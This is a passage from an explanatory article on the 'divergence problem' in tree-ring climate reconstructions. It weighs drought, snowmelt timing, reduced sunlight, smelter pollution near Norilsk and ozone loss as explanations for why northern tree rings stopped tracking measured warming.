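where T is summer temperature, b is the trees' response to one degree of warmth, D is a slow drift with some other cause, and e is random noise. The change from one year to the next is then

ΔP = b·ΔT + ΔD + Δe

If D falls over thirty years by just enough to cancel the effect of a warming, the chronology shows no warming. But D changes by only about a thirtieth of that amount in a single year, which is tiny compared with the usual difference between one summer and the next, so ring widths still differ between good summers and bad ones. This pattern is trend divergence, and the northern network fits it well.

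If b shrinks instead, a warm summer adds less to the ring than it used to, and the noise hides more of the effect. This reduces year-to-year agreement, as in the Alaskan composite. Greater noise would lower the correlation too. A smaller b also means that the rings record less of any warming, so a loss of year-to-year agreement will usually bring trend divergence with it. Trend divergence can also happen without a loss of year-to-year agreement, as *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research* (Esper and Frank, 2009) points out.

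The Alaskan drop is less certain than the two correlations suggest. With only 33 years of data, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about zero to 0.6, which nearly reaches the earlier value. But there was a similar drop at a treeline site in the north-east of the state, where *Varying boreal forest response to Arctic environmental change at the Firth River* (2011) reports good agreement between ring width and summer temperature from 1901 to 1950 and no significant relation from 1951 to 2001.

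Wood density in the Firth River spruces kept a reasonably stable year-to-year relation with July–August temperature throughout the century, so one measure can stop tracking temperature while another from the same site still does. Wide and dense rings were also more common after 1950 than in earlier centuries, so divergence does not necessarily mean that a forest is in decline.

### The size of the gap in degrees

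Across the hemisphere, the gap between reconstructed and measured temperatures depends on the reconstruction. D'Arrigo and colleagues compared three reconstructions, based mainly on ring width, with land temperatures north of 20°N. Measured temperatures rose by 0.28 °C per decade between 1970 and 1992. The reconstructions that used one growth curve for a whole region showed warming of about 0.20 °C per decade, so they missed a little under a third of the warming, or less than 0.2 °C over the period. A reconstruction that fitted separate curves to individual trees showed hardly any warming.

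In *A matter of divergence* (2007), Wilson, D'Arrigo and colleagues date the divergence between these ring-width reconstructions and measured temperatures to the mid-1980s. They date it to the 1960s for density-based reconstructions, which fall further below measured temperatures. Osborn and colleagues found that correcting for the decline during calibration lowered their reconstructed temperatures in the far north by around 0.5 °C.

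### Where it occurs

Osborn and colleagues mapped the density decline. They calculated the gap between measured and reconstructed temperature over all land north of 50°N, smoothed it, and correlated the gap in each small area with this smoothed series. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9 over much of central and eastern Canada and across northern Eurasia from central Scandinavia to eastern Siberia. It was near zero in the far west of North America and in north-western and south-eastern Europe.

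Other comparisons also show the problem mainly in the north. D'Arrigo and colleagues cite an analysis in which the variance that trees shared with temperature fell by 5–12% in more southern regions and by over 30% in some northern ones. They also describe a small study of 14 sites, in which ring widths turned downwards in recent decades at the eight sites between 55° and 70°N but not at the six between 30° and 55°N. They warn that there are too few records from the lower mid-latitudes, the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere to say where the problem stops.

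Latitude alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular forest shows divergence. The Taymyr Peninsula in Siberia has the northernmost conifers in the world. One set of larches there stopped responding to temperature after about 1970, while another long chronology from the same peninsula shows no divergence. In the Wrangell Mountains of south-eastern Alaska, ring width stopped following temperature after about 1970, but wood density at the same sites still followed it well enough to reconstruct summer temperatures back to 1593. On Alaska's Seward Peninsula, both ring width and density stopped following temperature.

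Wilson and colleagues looked for tree-ring records that still tracked temperature. They required each record to have at least ten ring series from 1750 onwards and a correlation above 0.40 with local temperature. They also checked whether the errors left after fitting rings to temperature showed a trend or were similar in neighbouring years, as they would if rings and temperature had diverged. Fifteen regional records passed, five of them from north of 60°N. They came from places as far apart as the Alps, Nepal, Mongolia, Colorado and northern Quebec, and none showed a recent divergence from local temperature lasting a decade or more.

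The fifteen records show that such forests exist, but not how common they are, because Wilson and colleagues selected them for their good fit. One record that failed came from Hokkaido, in northern Japan. Its year-to-year correlation with late-summer temperature was 0.48 between 1876 and 1997, but its trend departed from thermometer readings both before about 1920 and after about 1980. This is trend divergence in a single region, and some of it happened well before the usual date.

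The fifteen tree-ring records that followed their local temperatures rose on average by 0.18 °C per decade from 1970 to 2000, while the thermometer data for the hemisphere rose by 0.32 °C per decade. Because these records followed local temperatures, a loss of temperature sensitivity in the trees is unlikely to be the whole reason for the gap. The fifteen sites may have warmed differently from the hemisphere as a whole. The comparison also used annual temperatures, although most of the trees respond to summer temperatures. When Wilson and colleagues used daily maximum temperatures from May to August instead, the gap disappeared.

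### Forests that never recorded temperature well

Many northern trees may never have had much of a temperature signal to lose. The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 445 ring-width chronologies from pine, larch and spruce north of 60°N, from Scandinavia to the Pacific coast of Russia. Summers warmed in all 18 of the survey's subregions between 1951 and 2013, but rings narrowed significantly at 103 sites and widened significantly at only 30.

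The researchers also correlated ring width with June–July temperature over 1951–1990. Only 74 of the chronologies, or 16.6%, had a clearly significant positive correlation, and four-fifths of those came from north of 65°N. The share with such a correlation was 31% for spruce, 21% for larch and 6% for pine. Only five sites had a significant positive correlation with precipitation. The survey used the same season and detrending method for every site, so tailoring these to each forest would probably have revealed more temperature signals. Nearly 60% of the chronologies ended before 1996 and missed much of the recent warming.

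The other 83% can't be counted as cases of divergence, because the survey's correlations begin in 1951 and can't show whether a site responded to temperature before then. Many of these forests are probably too warm for temperature to be the main control on ring width. In a review of large-scale reconstructions, St. George (2019) likewise concludes that only a small fraction of the thousands of available ring-width chronologies are suitable for estimating temperature. Wood density is the better measure, but few density records are both long and up to date.

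Esper and Frank doubt that anyone knows how widespread divergence is, partly because trees with a weak temperature signal fail to match thermometer records in every period. A researcher who looks only at recent decades may mistake an ordinary mismatch for a new one. Their doubt applies much more to individual sites than to the network average, which had followed slow temperature changes closely for eighty years before diverging from them.

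The survey also found strong temperature signals during the decades of divergence. In its northern half, the average correlation with June–July temperature was 0.35, twice that in the southern half, and the best site reached 0.79. Many far-northern trees therefore still formed wider rings in warmer summers, as one would expect if the main northern problem is slow drift.

### What an explanation must account for

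Tree-ring records diverged from measured temperatures gradually and at different times. The divergence appeared in the northern network around 1950 or 1960, at several Alaskan and Siberian sites around 1970, and in the large ring-width reconstructions only in the mid-1980s. If the cause began everywhere at once, it must have affected some trees sooner than others.

An explanation also has to cover both ring width and density. Briffa and colleagues thought it unlikely that density had fallen just because trees were growing faster, as happens with fertilised trees in forestry experiments, since ring width had also fallen behind temperature. They also found that in white spruce from northern North America and larch from eastern Siberia, the area of new wood added to the trunk each year grew almost steadily from about 1850 to 1940 and then levelled off, although the climate later warmed.

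None of the proposed causes easily explains where divergence occurred. Drought or late snow can explain why one forest diverged and another did not, but it would have to affect trees on several continents within a few decades. Pollution, weaker sunlight or more ultraviolet radiation could act on that scale, but would have to leave unaffected the forests where growth still tracks temperature. Briffa and colleagues thought the change was widespread enough to suggest at least one hemisphere-wide factor. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that divergence is probably not a single phenomenon with a single cause. The contrast between the northern network and Alaska favours their view, because a slow drift and a weaker response to each summer are different problems and may have different causes.

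Trees at the same site can also respond differently to warming. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe four white spruce sites in and around Lake Clark National Park in southern Alaska. At two of them, the growth of some trees diverged from temperature after 1950, while others grew faster as the climate warmed. Lloyd (2013) also notes that responses to climate can vary greatly between individual trees. Trees at one site share nearly the same air, sunlight and summer temperatures, so a change in any of these could explain the difference in growth only if the trees, or the ground beneath them, already differed.

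## Causes in heat, drought and snow

Once summers at the treeline are warm enough, lack of water, rather than lack of warmth, can limit tree growth. Further heat then reduces growth by drying the trees out.

In a simple model of the effect, a tree's yearly growth is the smaller of the growth that warmth allows and the growth that water allows. Warmth allows 0.1 × T, where T is the summer temperature. Water allows W − 0.06 × T, because a hotter summer uses up more water. W is 2.0 for a tree on moist ground and 1.8 for its neighbour on dry ground.

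| Summer temperature (°C) | Growth on moist ground | Growth on dry ground | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 13 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 14 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

Up to 11 °C the two trees grow identically, and a calibration on those years would look excellent. At 12 °C warmth still increases one tree's growth but reduces the other's. A chronology that averages them stays between 1.10 and 1.14 while the summers warm from 11 to 13 °C, so it barely reflects the warming. Real trees don't switch this abruptly, but researchers have reported each part of the pattern in northern forests.

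### How warm air makes a narrow ring

Leaves take in carbon dioxide through small pores (stomata), which also let water vapour escape. The rate of loss depends on the gap between the vapour the air contains and the most it could contain. That maximum rises by roughly 7% per degree, but the gap can grow much faster. If air at 15 °C and 60% humidity warms by two degrees without gaining moisture, the gap widens by about a third. A tree can therefore run short of water even in a summer with normal rain.

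When the roots can't supply water as fast as the needles lose it, tension rises in the water inside the trunk, and air bubbles may block the tubes that carry it. Spruces avoid this by closing the pores in their needles early. White spruce shuts them almost completely at about half the tension at which its wood would lose half its capacity to carry water. But closed pores also keep out carbon dioxide, so the tree makes less sugar. It still burns sugar to stay alive, and burns it faster in the heat, so less remains for new wood. Water shortage also limits growth directly, because new cells need water pressure to swell.

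Leaves normally take up proportionally less of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than the air contains. When drought closes their pores, they use up the carbon dioxide trapped inside and take in more of the carbon-13 they would otherwise have left. A rising share of carbon-13 in the rings is therefore a sign of drought.

### Drought in Alaska

The best-known case for drought is *Reduced growth of Alaska white spruce in the twentieth century* (Barber, Juday and Finney, 2000). According to a review by D'Arrigo and colleagues, the study measured ring width, wood density and carbon-13 in 20 productive, closed-canopy stands in the Alaskan interior. Barber and colleagues compared the trees with an index combining temperature and precipitation, which showed unprecedented warm and dry conditions in the late twentieth century. The fastest-growing trees had lost the most sensitivity to temperature. Barber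 and colleagues concluded that heat-induced drought was the cause.

These stands, however, are a poor test of divergence. Trees in productive interior forest respond less to temperature than treeline trees do, and Esper and Frank cite the study as a case where a weak temperature signal could be mistaken for a new break in the relation between growth and temperature. Later evidence from randomly located plots across interior Alaska supports them. Cores from these plots show that black and white spruce grew less in warm summers throughout the roughly 100-year weather record from Fairbanks, with little sign that this relation had changed. Growth peaked around 1940, declined, and then levelled off. Carbon-13 in the cores shifted by less than 0.5 parts per thousand over the century, whereas some earlier studies had found shifts of about 2 parts per thousand.

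Water clearly limited these trees. Their growth increased with August rain between about 40 and 80 millimetres but not beyond that, as expected once water is no longer the limiting factor. But the trees had always grown less in warm summers, so they had no positive temperature signal to lose.

The statewide composite of ring widths gives better evidence for a switch. D'Arrigo and colleagues found that as its correlation with summer temperature faded, its correlation with July–August precipitation rose from weakly negative early in the twentieth century to between 0.3 and 0.4 at the end. The timing fits the drought explanation better than the size of the change does. Temperature had accounted for 25–36% of the variation in ring width, while precipitation came to account for only 9–16%. Drought depends on heat and water stored in the soil as well as rainfall, so this comparison probably understates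 the role of water.

Differences between sites give some further support for heat and drought as causes. Lloyd and Fastie (2002) examined eight treeline sites in Alaska and found that after about 1950, warmer temperatures were associated with reduced growth everywhere except in the wettest region, the Alaska Range. Declines were more common at the warmer and drier sites.

### An optimum temperature in the Yukon

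The model's growth curve rises to a peak and then falls. D'Arrigo, Kaufmann and colleagues (2004), in *Thresholds for warming-induced growth decline at elevational tree line in the Yukon*, reported such a curve for white spruce at a site called Twisted Tree–Heartrot Hill. They first fitted a straight-line model to ring widths and temperatures from before 1965. It predicted rings that were consistently too wide for 1965–1999. They then fitted a quadratic:

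R = a + b₁T + b₂T²

Here R is the ring-width index and T is the average July–August temperature at Dawson, the nearest station with a long record. Because b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve is an inverted U that peaks at T = −b₁/(2b₂), which is 11.3 °C for the fitted values. The later review gives separate optima of 12.4 °C for July and 10.0 °C for August, which average 11.2 °C. Dawson's summers had consistently exceeded these temperatures since the 1960s.

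Such a curve cannot be read backwards. Written in degrees and measured from its peak, the Yukon curve is

R = R_max − 36.3 × (T − 11.3)²

and solving for temperature gives two answers:

T = 11.3 ± √((R_max − R)/36.3)

A ring 145 index units below the maximum fits a summer of 9.3 °C and one of 13.3 °C equally well. A researcher would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as a second proxy that responds differently to heat. Ring width is also a less precise measure of temperature near the peak. A summer half a degree above or below the optimum changes the index by only nine units, which ordinary noise would easily hide.

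The evidence for this curve is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the optimum is 7.0 to 17.6 °C. The decline is based on fewer and fewer cores, from 67 in 1965 to 10 in 1998. Dawson is about 125 kilometres from the trees and 900 metres lower, and D'Arrigo and colleagues estimate that summers at the site could be 3.5 °C cooler. The optimum in the air around the trees would then be only about 7.8 °C. That seems low for a limit set by heat, given that white spruce across Alaska forms wider rings as May–July temperatures rise to 11 or 12 °C.

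The quadratic may also have fitted a slow drift rather than a curved response to temperature. The rings and the Dawson temperatures agreed poorly from year to year, and most of their relationship came from slow changes. If something other than temperature had reduced growth after 1965 while summers warmed, the warmest years would still have had narrow rings and the fit would have produced an inverted U. The statistical tests showed that the quadratic left no trend unexplained, but, as noted in the study, they cannot establish a physical cause.

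In their 2007 review, D'Arrigo and colleagues cautioned that they had used a version of the Dawson temperature record adjusted for changes at the station, and that a second version, which Canadian researchers corrected from the same raw readings, shows less warming. If the second version is more accurate, the divergence at the site is considerably weaker, though still present, and the optima need revising. Esper and Frank advise interpreting this study cautiously because the far north has few neighbouring stations against which to check such adjustments.

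### Neighbouring trees with opposite responses

If water supply varies over short distances, some trees at a site should pass their optimum before others. Driscoll and colleagues (2005) proposed this explanation for the mixed growth at Lake Clark in southern Alaska, where annual temperature had risen by about 2 °C and annual precipitation had fallen by about 5 centimetres since the 1940s. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, Driscoll's team attributed the decline in some trees to drought late in the growing season, which small differences in the ground may have confined to part of each stand.

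Wilmking, D'Arrigo and colleagues (2005), in *Increased temperature sensitivity and divergent growth trends in circumpolar boreal forests*, looked for the same split at eight sites around the Arctic and in Mongolia. They grouped trees with similar recent growth instead of averaging all the trees at a site, and compared each tree's growth with monthly temperatures. They called trees with a significant positive correlation "positive responders" and those with a significant negative one "negative responders". The last two columns of the table below give each group's correlation with May–August temperature after 1960, smoothed over five years.

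| Site | Positive responders | Negative responders | No clear response | Correlation, positive group | Correlation, negative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 43 | 14 | 14 | not significant | −0.42 |
| Coppermine, Canada | 31 | 38 | 30 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| Mackenzie Mountains, Canada | 8 | 21 | 13 | 0.80 | −0.77 |
| Alaska Range | 207 | 223 | 170 | 0.47 | −0.78 |
| Markovo, eastern Siberia | 13 | 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −0.33 |
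| Mongolia | 16 | 17 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.49 |
| Polar Urals | 11 | 17 | 29 | not significant | 0.55 |
| Torneträsk, Sweden | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Of the 938 trees, 337 responded positively to temperature and 343 negatively. Averaging them into one chronology largely cancels the opposite responses. Wilmking and colleagues therefore argued that part of the reported loss of sensitivity came from averaging, and that most individual trees had become more sensitive to temperature after 1960. If so, the wood still contains some temperature information even where the site chronology has lost it.

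The sorting itself could produce much of this result. Esper and Frank warn that choosing trees by their recent trends or their fit to recent temperatures risks circular reasoning. If every tree's growth drifted at random, some trees would trend up during a warming and others down. Sorting them by correlation with temperature would then produce two groups that diverge in those decades and look alike before. The comparison of sensitivity before and after 1960 has the same flaw, because the researchers chose the groups for their recent behaviour. The group labels are also imprecise. At Torneträsk and in the Polar Urals, even the "negative" group grew more in warm summers, because a negative correlation with a single month was enough to place a tree there.

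Chance would not explain why the mix of responses varies with moisture, however. In *Recent climate warming forces contrasting growth responses of white spruce at treeline* (2004), Wilmking, Juday and colleagues systematically sampled 1,558 spruces at 13 Alaskan sites. Above certain temperatures, some trees grew more and others grew less, in proportions that varied with regional and local moisture. On Alaskan floodplains, too, the positive responders grow mainly in the west of the state, downriver from the interior, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Differences in water supply probably account for part of the split, though sorting the trees into groups exaggerates it. This explanation fits the Alaska Range less well, since 37% of the trees sampled there in 2005 were negative responders, even though it was the wet exception in Lloyd and Fastie's study.

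### Late snow in Siberia

Snow can shorten the growing season even while summers warm. Vaganov and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of snowfall and melt timing on tree growth in subarctic Eurasia*, combined tree-ring records from the Siberian Arctic with a computer model of ring growth. They noted that winter precipitation had increased over the century in many subarctic regions. Deeper snow takes longer to melt and keeps the frozen soil beneath it cold, so the cambium starts dividing later.

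These trees respond most strongly to temperature early in the season, and when late snow delays growth, they miss part of that sensitive period. The ring is then narrower, and early-summer warmth has less effect on it. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that radial growth at some northern sites lasts only four weeks, so a one-week delay could remove a quarter of the season. Late snow could therefore cause both trend divergence and a loss of year-to-year agreement.

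Observations of growing trees support part of this chain. *Multi-scale Influence of Snowmelt on Xylogenesis of Black Spruce* reports that in forests with snow on the ground for 173 to 199 days a year, the date of complete melt affected when wood formation began. Over the long term, snowmelt was also related to how long wood formation lasted and how many cells the trees produced. Over the short term, it was related only to the starting date, so one late spring does not necessarily produce a narrow ring.

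Recent changes in eastern Siberia conflict with the delayed-snowmelt hypothesis. *Arctic amplification causes earlier onset of seasonal tree growth in northeastern Siberia*, based on 54 larches in the Omoloy river basin, found that growth now starts earlier. Delayed melting may have contributed to divergence in the 1960s, but it can't explain why it persists where spring now comes earlier. An earlier spring may itself weaken the temperature signal. Agapova, Esper and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Blue Intensity chronologies from Siberian larch reveal robust summer temperature signals*, cite research suggesting that warming and earlier snowmelt are making temperature less limiting for larches in this region.

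### Cool and moist sites

If drought is the main cause, trees with plenty of water should keep their temperature signal. D'Arrigo, Jacoby and colleagues studied white spruce at sites with moderate soil moisture and no obvious drought stress along two remote Canadian rivers, the Thelon and the Coppermine (*Tree growth and inferred temperature variability at the North American Arctic treeline*, 2009).

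At the Thelon site, the correlation between ring width and July–August temperature fell from 0.56 in 1950–1979 to 0.06 in 1980–2002. It fell just as far with slow variation filtered out, so a difference in trend was not the only reason. Over the same period, the correlation with spring and summer precipitation became positive and significant. Trees can evidently become short of water even at a site that looks moist.

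The Coppermine trees are harder to explain by drought. Their correlation with June–July temperature dropped from 0.36 to 0.06, but their rings did not narrow and their correlation with precipitation stayed weak and generally negative. The drop may be due to chance, since the later period has only 24 years and the 95% confidence interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.35 to 0.45, which includes the earlier value.

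Evidence from Siberia shows that heat matters, but is less clear about drought. *Assessment of non-stationary tree growth responses in the forest-tundra and southern taiga* (Kirdyanov, Arzac and colleagues, 2025) compared larches in the world's northernmost patch of forest with larches more than 1,600 kilometres away in the southern taiga. July averages 12.6 °C at the northern site and 18.3 °C at the southern one. Divergence was much stronger in the south. In the north, the relation between wood density and summer temperature remained strong and stable, even though summers there had warmed by 0.86 °C per decade since 1990.

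That contrast would be expected if temperature stops limiting growth first where summers are already warm. But ring width in the southern taiga had no significant relation with precipitation, and the rings became wider between 1949 and 2021. Density there was lower in wet summers, which is the opposite of a drought response. Kirdyanov and colleagues suggest that the southern trees passed a tipping point as the climate warmed and human pressure grew, but this does not explain what limits them now.

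Agapova and colleagues examined larches at six cold sites spread over 4,100 kilometres, from the Urals to north-eastern Siberia. They measured how much blue light the wood reflects, a cheaper substitute for X-ray density. From 1961 to 2020, the best of their measures had correlations of 0.70 and 0.67 with June–July temperature at two of the sites, while correlations with precipitation were weak. They removed slow trends from both the tree and climate data, so their result shows that year-to-year agreement persisted, but not whether the trends diverged. They also chose sites where temperature limits growth.

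Moisture seems to determine how a forest's growth responds to warming. *Divergent growth patterns and climate-growth relationships of Larix gmelinii* compared larches in three climates and found that warming had increased drought stress in north-eastern China and Mongolia, whereas growth on the humid island of Sakhalin had come to depend more on temperature.

Drought is a less convincing explanation for the density decline across the northern network. Trees that run short of water in hot summers should lose their year-to-year agreement with temperature, as the Alaskan and Thelon trees did. The network's trees largely kept that agreement even as their long-term density trend fell below the temperature trend, and their sites were generally cool and moist. A gradual loss of soil moisture might lower density every year without changing the response to individual summers, but so might a gradual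 loss of sunlight, even in trees with enough water.

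## Causes in sunlight and pollution

A loss of sunlight could produce the slow drift in the northern network because it would reduce growth in warm and cool summers alike. The Vaganov–Shashkin model, a computer model of ring growth, multiplies the growth that temperature or water allows by a factor for sunlight. Suppose water is plentiful and warmth allows growth of 0.1 × T, as in the earlier example. In full light, a summer of 10 °C gives growth of 1.00. If sunlight then falls by 10% while summers warm to 11.1 °C, growth is 0.9 × 1.11, which is 1.00 again, so the chronology shows no warming. But a summer one degree warmer than the last still adds 0.09 to growth, compared with 0.10 before, so ring growth still varies with temperature from year to year.

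### Global and Arctic dimming

Dimming is a decline in the sunlight that reaches the ground. Air pollution causes it partly through aerosols, tiny airborne particles that scatter and absorb light. Cloud droplets also form around these particles, so pollution can make clouds more reflective and longer-lasting. Dark particles, however, heat the air around them and may dissolve cloud. According to SpaceNews, climate scientist Martin Wild found the same long swings in sunlight under cloudless skies, which suggests that pollution itself was a major contributor.

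D'Arrigo and colleagues give an average decline of 4–6% in sunlight reaching the ground between 1961 and 1990. For the Arctic, they cite *Global dimming* (Stanhill and Cohen, 2001), which found a decline of 3.7% per decade at stations in North America, Scandinavia and eastern Siberia. *20th century changes in surface solar irradiance in simulations and observations* (Romanou, Liepert and colleagues, 2007) cites local declines ranging from about 2% per decade in some rural areas of the former Soviet Union to 10% in Hong Kong. Ground and satellite measurements can also differ considerably.

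Northern trees may be especially short of light because their forests are relatively cloudy and their growing season is short. The sun is also low, so its rays cross more of the atmosphere. When the sun is 60° from the vertical, its rays pass through about twice as much air as when it is overhead. A haze that removes 10% of the direct beam from an overhead sun therefore removes 19% at that angle, though some of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

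Arctic haze, the polluted air that collects over the far north, is worst in winter and spring. Trees that grow only between June and August largely escape it, so changes in summer cloud probably matter more to them. Scattered light can help a forest because it reaches shaded needles that direct sunlight misses. After the Pinatubo eruption of 1991, for example, one mid-latitude forest photosynthesised more on cloudless days. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether dimming slows growth in the north.

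### Cloudy forests compared with clear ones

If lack of light caused divergence, trees whose growth is most limited by light should diverge most. Stine and Huybers (2014), in *Arctic tree rings as recorders of variations in light availability*, tested this on 263 wood-density chronologies from north of 50°N. They used typical cloud cover to estimate how strongly light limits growth at each site, and made a similar estimate for temperature. They then split the sites at the median of each measure into four groups: cloudy and cold, cloudy and warm, clear and cold, and clear and warm.

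Volcanic eruptions provided one test, because they both cool and darken the Arctic. Stine and Huybers averaged the density changes around the 15 largest eruptions between 1300 and 1950. Density dropped significantly more in cloudy regions than in clear ones. The drop was also larger in the cloudy, warm group than in the clear, cold one, whereas cooling alone should have affected the cold sites most. Eruptions also disturb winds and clouds, so some regions may have cooled more than others, and there are no thermometer readings for most of these eruptions.

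The other test covered 1955 to 1975, when Arctic sunlight fell by an estimated 10% or so. This was about half the dimming that followed Pinatubo, but it lasted much longer. Average temperature at the sites rose by 0.13 °C per decade while density fell by 0.21 standard deviations per decade. Stine and Huybers removed the part of each density series that local temperature could explain, then measured the trend in the remainder. The remainder showed a distinct decline in both cloudy groups, a less distinct one in the clear, warm group, and none in the clear, cold group.

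Across individual chronologies, the size of the fall in density correlated with light limitation at only 0.32. Averaging neighbouring chronologies within large grid boxes reduced the noise and raised the correlation to 0.65. The relation had the same direction in all seven tree species tested separately, but was statistically significant in only four. It also appeared in ring width and remained after signal-free detrending, so the ordinary distortion at the ends of a chronology is unlikely to explain it. Water shortage had no significant relation with the fall in density.

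This is better evidence than a match between two trends, because the sunlight explanation also predicts where divergence should be weak. But Stine and Huybers did not measure sunlight at the trees, and cloudy forests differ from clear ones in other ways. Their test also stops in 1975, after which coverage in the density collection drops steeply.

Stine and Huybers's map of divergence also differs from the one Briffa and colleagues published in 1998. Briffa's team rescaled temperature and density and subtracted one from the other, whereas Stine and Huybers used regression. The two methods give maps that correlate at only 0.27. In artificial data containing a known effect of light, regression detected the effect in 80% of trials and the older method in 48%, a good reason to prefer regression when looking for such an effect. But because the maps differ, light may explain the newer one better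 than the one that first made divergence well known.

### The dead forests around Norilsk

Norilsk is a mining city about 300 kilometres north of the Arctic Circle in central Siberia. Its smelters process sulphur-rich nickel and copper ore and released about 1.8 million tonnes of pollutants in 2018, 98% of it sulphur dioxide. Kirdyanov, Krusic and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological and conceptual consequences of Arctic pollution*, studied 46 living and 503 dead larches and spruces at eight sites along a line of about 150 kilometres through the area. They crossdated the dead trees against chronologies from unaffected forests and took the year after each tree's last ring as its year of death.

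The prevailing winds blow from the west. Trees at the reference site, 50 kilometres west of the city, had no visible pollution damage, but about half the trees at a site 28 kilometres west were dead. At five sites downwind, all the larches within 69 kilometres had died by the early 1980s. At the most distant site, 85 kilometres to the south-east, about a quarter of the larches and most of the spruces survived. Pollution has destroyed some 24,000 square kilometres of forest since the 1960s.

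The timing of the tree deaths matches the history of the smelters. Downwind trees began to die in 1938, the year experimental smelting began, but until the 1960s no more than 5% died each year at the two sites nearest the smelters. Then a new mine opened, sulphur emissions rose, and the death rate at one of these sites reached 30% a year.

The wood also contains traces of the pollution. Kirdyanov and colleagues used X-rays to measure sulphur, copper and nickel ring by ring in samples from three of the sites. At the heavily polluted downwind site the levels peaked in the late 1960s, while living trees at the reference site showed no comparable rise. Topsoil downwind held about seven times as much sulphur and 20 times as much nickel as soil at the reference site.

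The evidence from location, timing and chemistry leaves little doubt that the smelters killed these trees. Pollution also made the surviving trees unreliable as a temperature record. The correlation between ring width near Norilsk and June-to-August temperature fell from 0.42 in 1924–1969 to 0.02 in 1970–2015. But because these trees grew in poisoned air and soil, they are poor evidence of how dimming affects forests a thousand kilometres away.

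### A growth model with less sunlight

For the distant forests, Kirdyanov and colleagues used a simplified version of the Vaganov–Shashkin model that runs on monthly temperature and precipitation. They averaged ring widths from seven sites across more than 1,400 kilometres, far enough from Norilsk to escape direct damage. They fitted the model's 12 settings to data from 1901–1942 and tested it on data from 1943–2015.

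With constant sunlight in the model, simulated growth followed measured growth until about 1970, then rose with temperature while measured growth fell. When the researchers reduced the sunlight, simulated growth followed measured growth to 2018. The table gives the correlations between simulated and measured ring width after smoothing over ten years.

| Version of the model | 1901–1969 | 1970–2018 |
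|---|---|---|
| Constant sunlight | 0.48 | −0.38 |
| Reduced sunlight | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The improvement is large, but the sunlight in the model is itself a proxy. Kirdyanov and colleagues had no long record of sunlight for the region, so they inferred it from the difference between each day's highest and lowest temperatures, which cloud narrows by keeping days cooler and nights warmer. They assumed a straight-line relation, smoothed the temperature range over 21 years, and chose the conversion to sunlight that gave the best results, 0.03 °C for each watt per square metre. They therefore tuned the sunlight proxy partly to the tree rings it was supposed to explain. When they took sunlight from a reanalysis, which uses a weather model and old observations to reconstruct past conditions, the results were unsatisfactory.

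The test years were also not fully independent, because the researchers chose the model settings that fitted best over both the calibration and the verification years. That choice partly ensured good agreement after 1942. The smoothing also leaves little to test. By the National Research Council's rough rule, 49 years of data contain only about five independent pieces of information about changes this slow. Many other series that drifted in the right direction after 1970 would probably have improved the fit too.

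The Siberian trees may instead have responded to daytime temperature, since they photosynthesise during the day. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a study in the southern Canadian Cordillera, the broad belt of mountains in western Canada, in which ring width and density diverged from mean summer temperatures but not from daytime maximums, which had risen more slowly. The daily maximum is roughly the mean plus half the daily range, so adding the daily range to a model that uses mean temperature gives it information about daytime warmth as well as light. Dimming could still be involved, since less sunlight is one reason why days might warm more slowly than nights, but under this explanation it would affect the trees through temperature.

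A year later, in *Arctic aerosols and the ‘Divergence Problem’ in dendroclimatology*, Büntgen, Kirdyanov and colleagues (2021) called dimming a "plausible" large-scale explanation and asked for the same modelling across the rest of the northern forests. They acknowledged that northern North America, Russia and China have few measurements of pollution, cloud and sunlight from the first half of the twentieth century. Without those measurements, nobody can check directly how much light these forests lost.

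They also argue that if modern pollution caused divergence, the uniformity assumption still holds for earlier centuries. That would follow if sunlight had been steady before industry, but they list eruptions and wildfires as natural sources of aerosols. Although modern pollution may be unprecedented, the volcanic test by Stine and Huybers indicates that trees responded to darkening by aerosols long before 1900.

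### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can impair photosynthesis. If the ozone layer thins, more of this radiation reaches the ground and trees might grow less, even if visible light stays the same. In their 1998 paper, Briffa and colleagues listed ultraviolet light as a possible cause of the divergence, along with carbon dioxide, pollutants, soil chemistry and dimming, and suggested that more than one might be acting at once.

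Briffa, Osborn and Schweingruber (2004) then examined ozone directly in *Large-scale temperature inferences from tree rings*. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, Briffa's team used satellite measurements, which showed that ozone had declined over all land north of 40°N since 1979. They compared ozone with the variation in wood density that temperature did not explain and found marginally significant correlations in some northern regions, but described these results as "very preliminary".

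The evidence does not support a stronger claim. The satellite ozone record begins almost two decades after tree-ring density and temperature began to diverge, so it can't show whether ozone loss was the initial cause. Few density chronologies extend far beyond 1979, and a handful of marginal results from several regions could easily be due to chance. Experimental evidence that ultraviolet-B harms photosynthesis is also limited and comes from only some kinds of plant.

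### Why the cause remains unsettled

Sunlight recovered in many places, which weakens the case for dimming as an explanation of continuing divergence. Wild, Gilgen and colleagues (2005), in *From Dimming to Brightening*, reported widespread brightening since the late 1980s. *Observed and Modeled Trends in Downward Surface Shortwave Radiation Over Land* finds substantial brightening over the continents from 1980 to 2024. If dimming alone had caused the divergence, the gap between ring growth and temperature should have begun to narrow. Instead, the large ring-width reconstructions diverged from temperature in the mid-1980s, shortly before or even during the recovery.

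Defenders of the dimming hypothesis can reply that the far north may not have shared in the recent brightening. *Global Dimming and Brightening* reports that brightening continued after 2000 at many stations in Europe and the United States, but levelled off in Japan and possibly reversed in China. According to EurekAlert!, climate models project that polar regions will darken as the world warms, while northern mid-latitudes brighten. The reply is fair, but it relies on a region with few long measurements. The timing is also uncertain, even among supporters. Stine and Huybers place the greatest Arctic dimming between 1955 and 1975, while the daily temperature range in the Norilsk study suggests that dimming began in the early 1970s.

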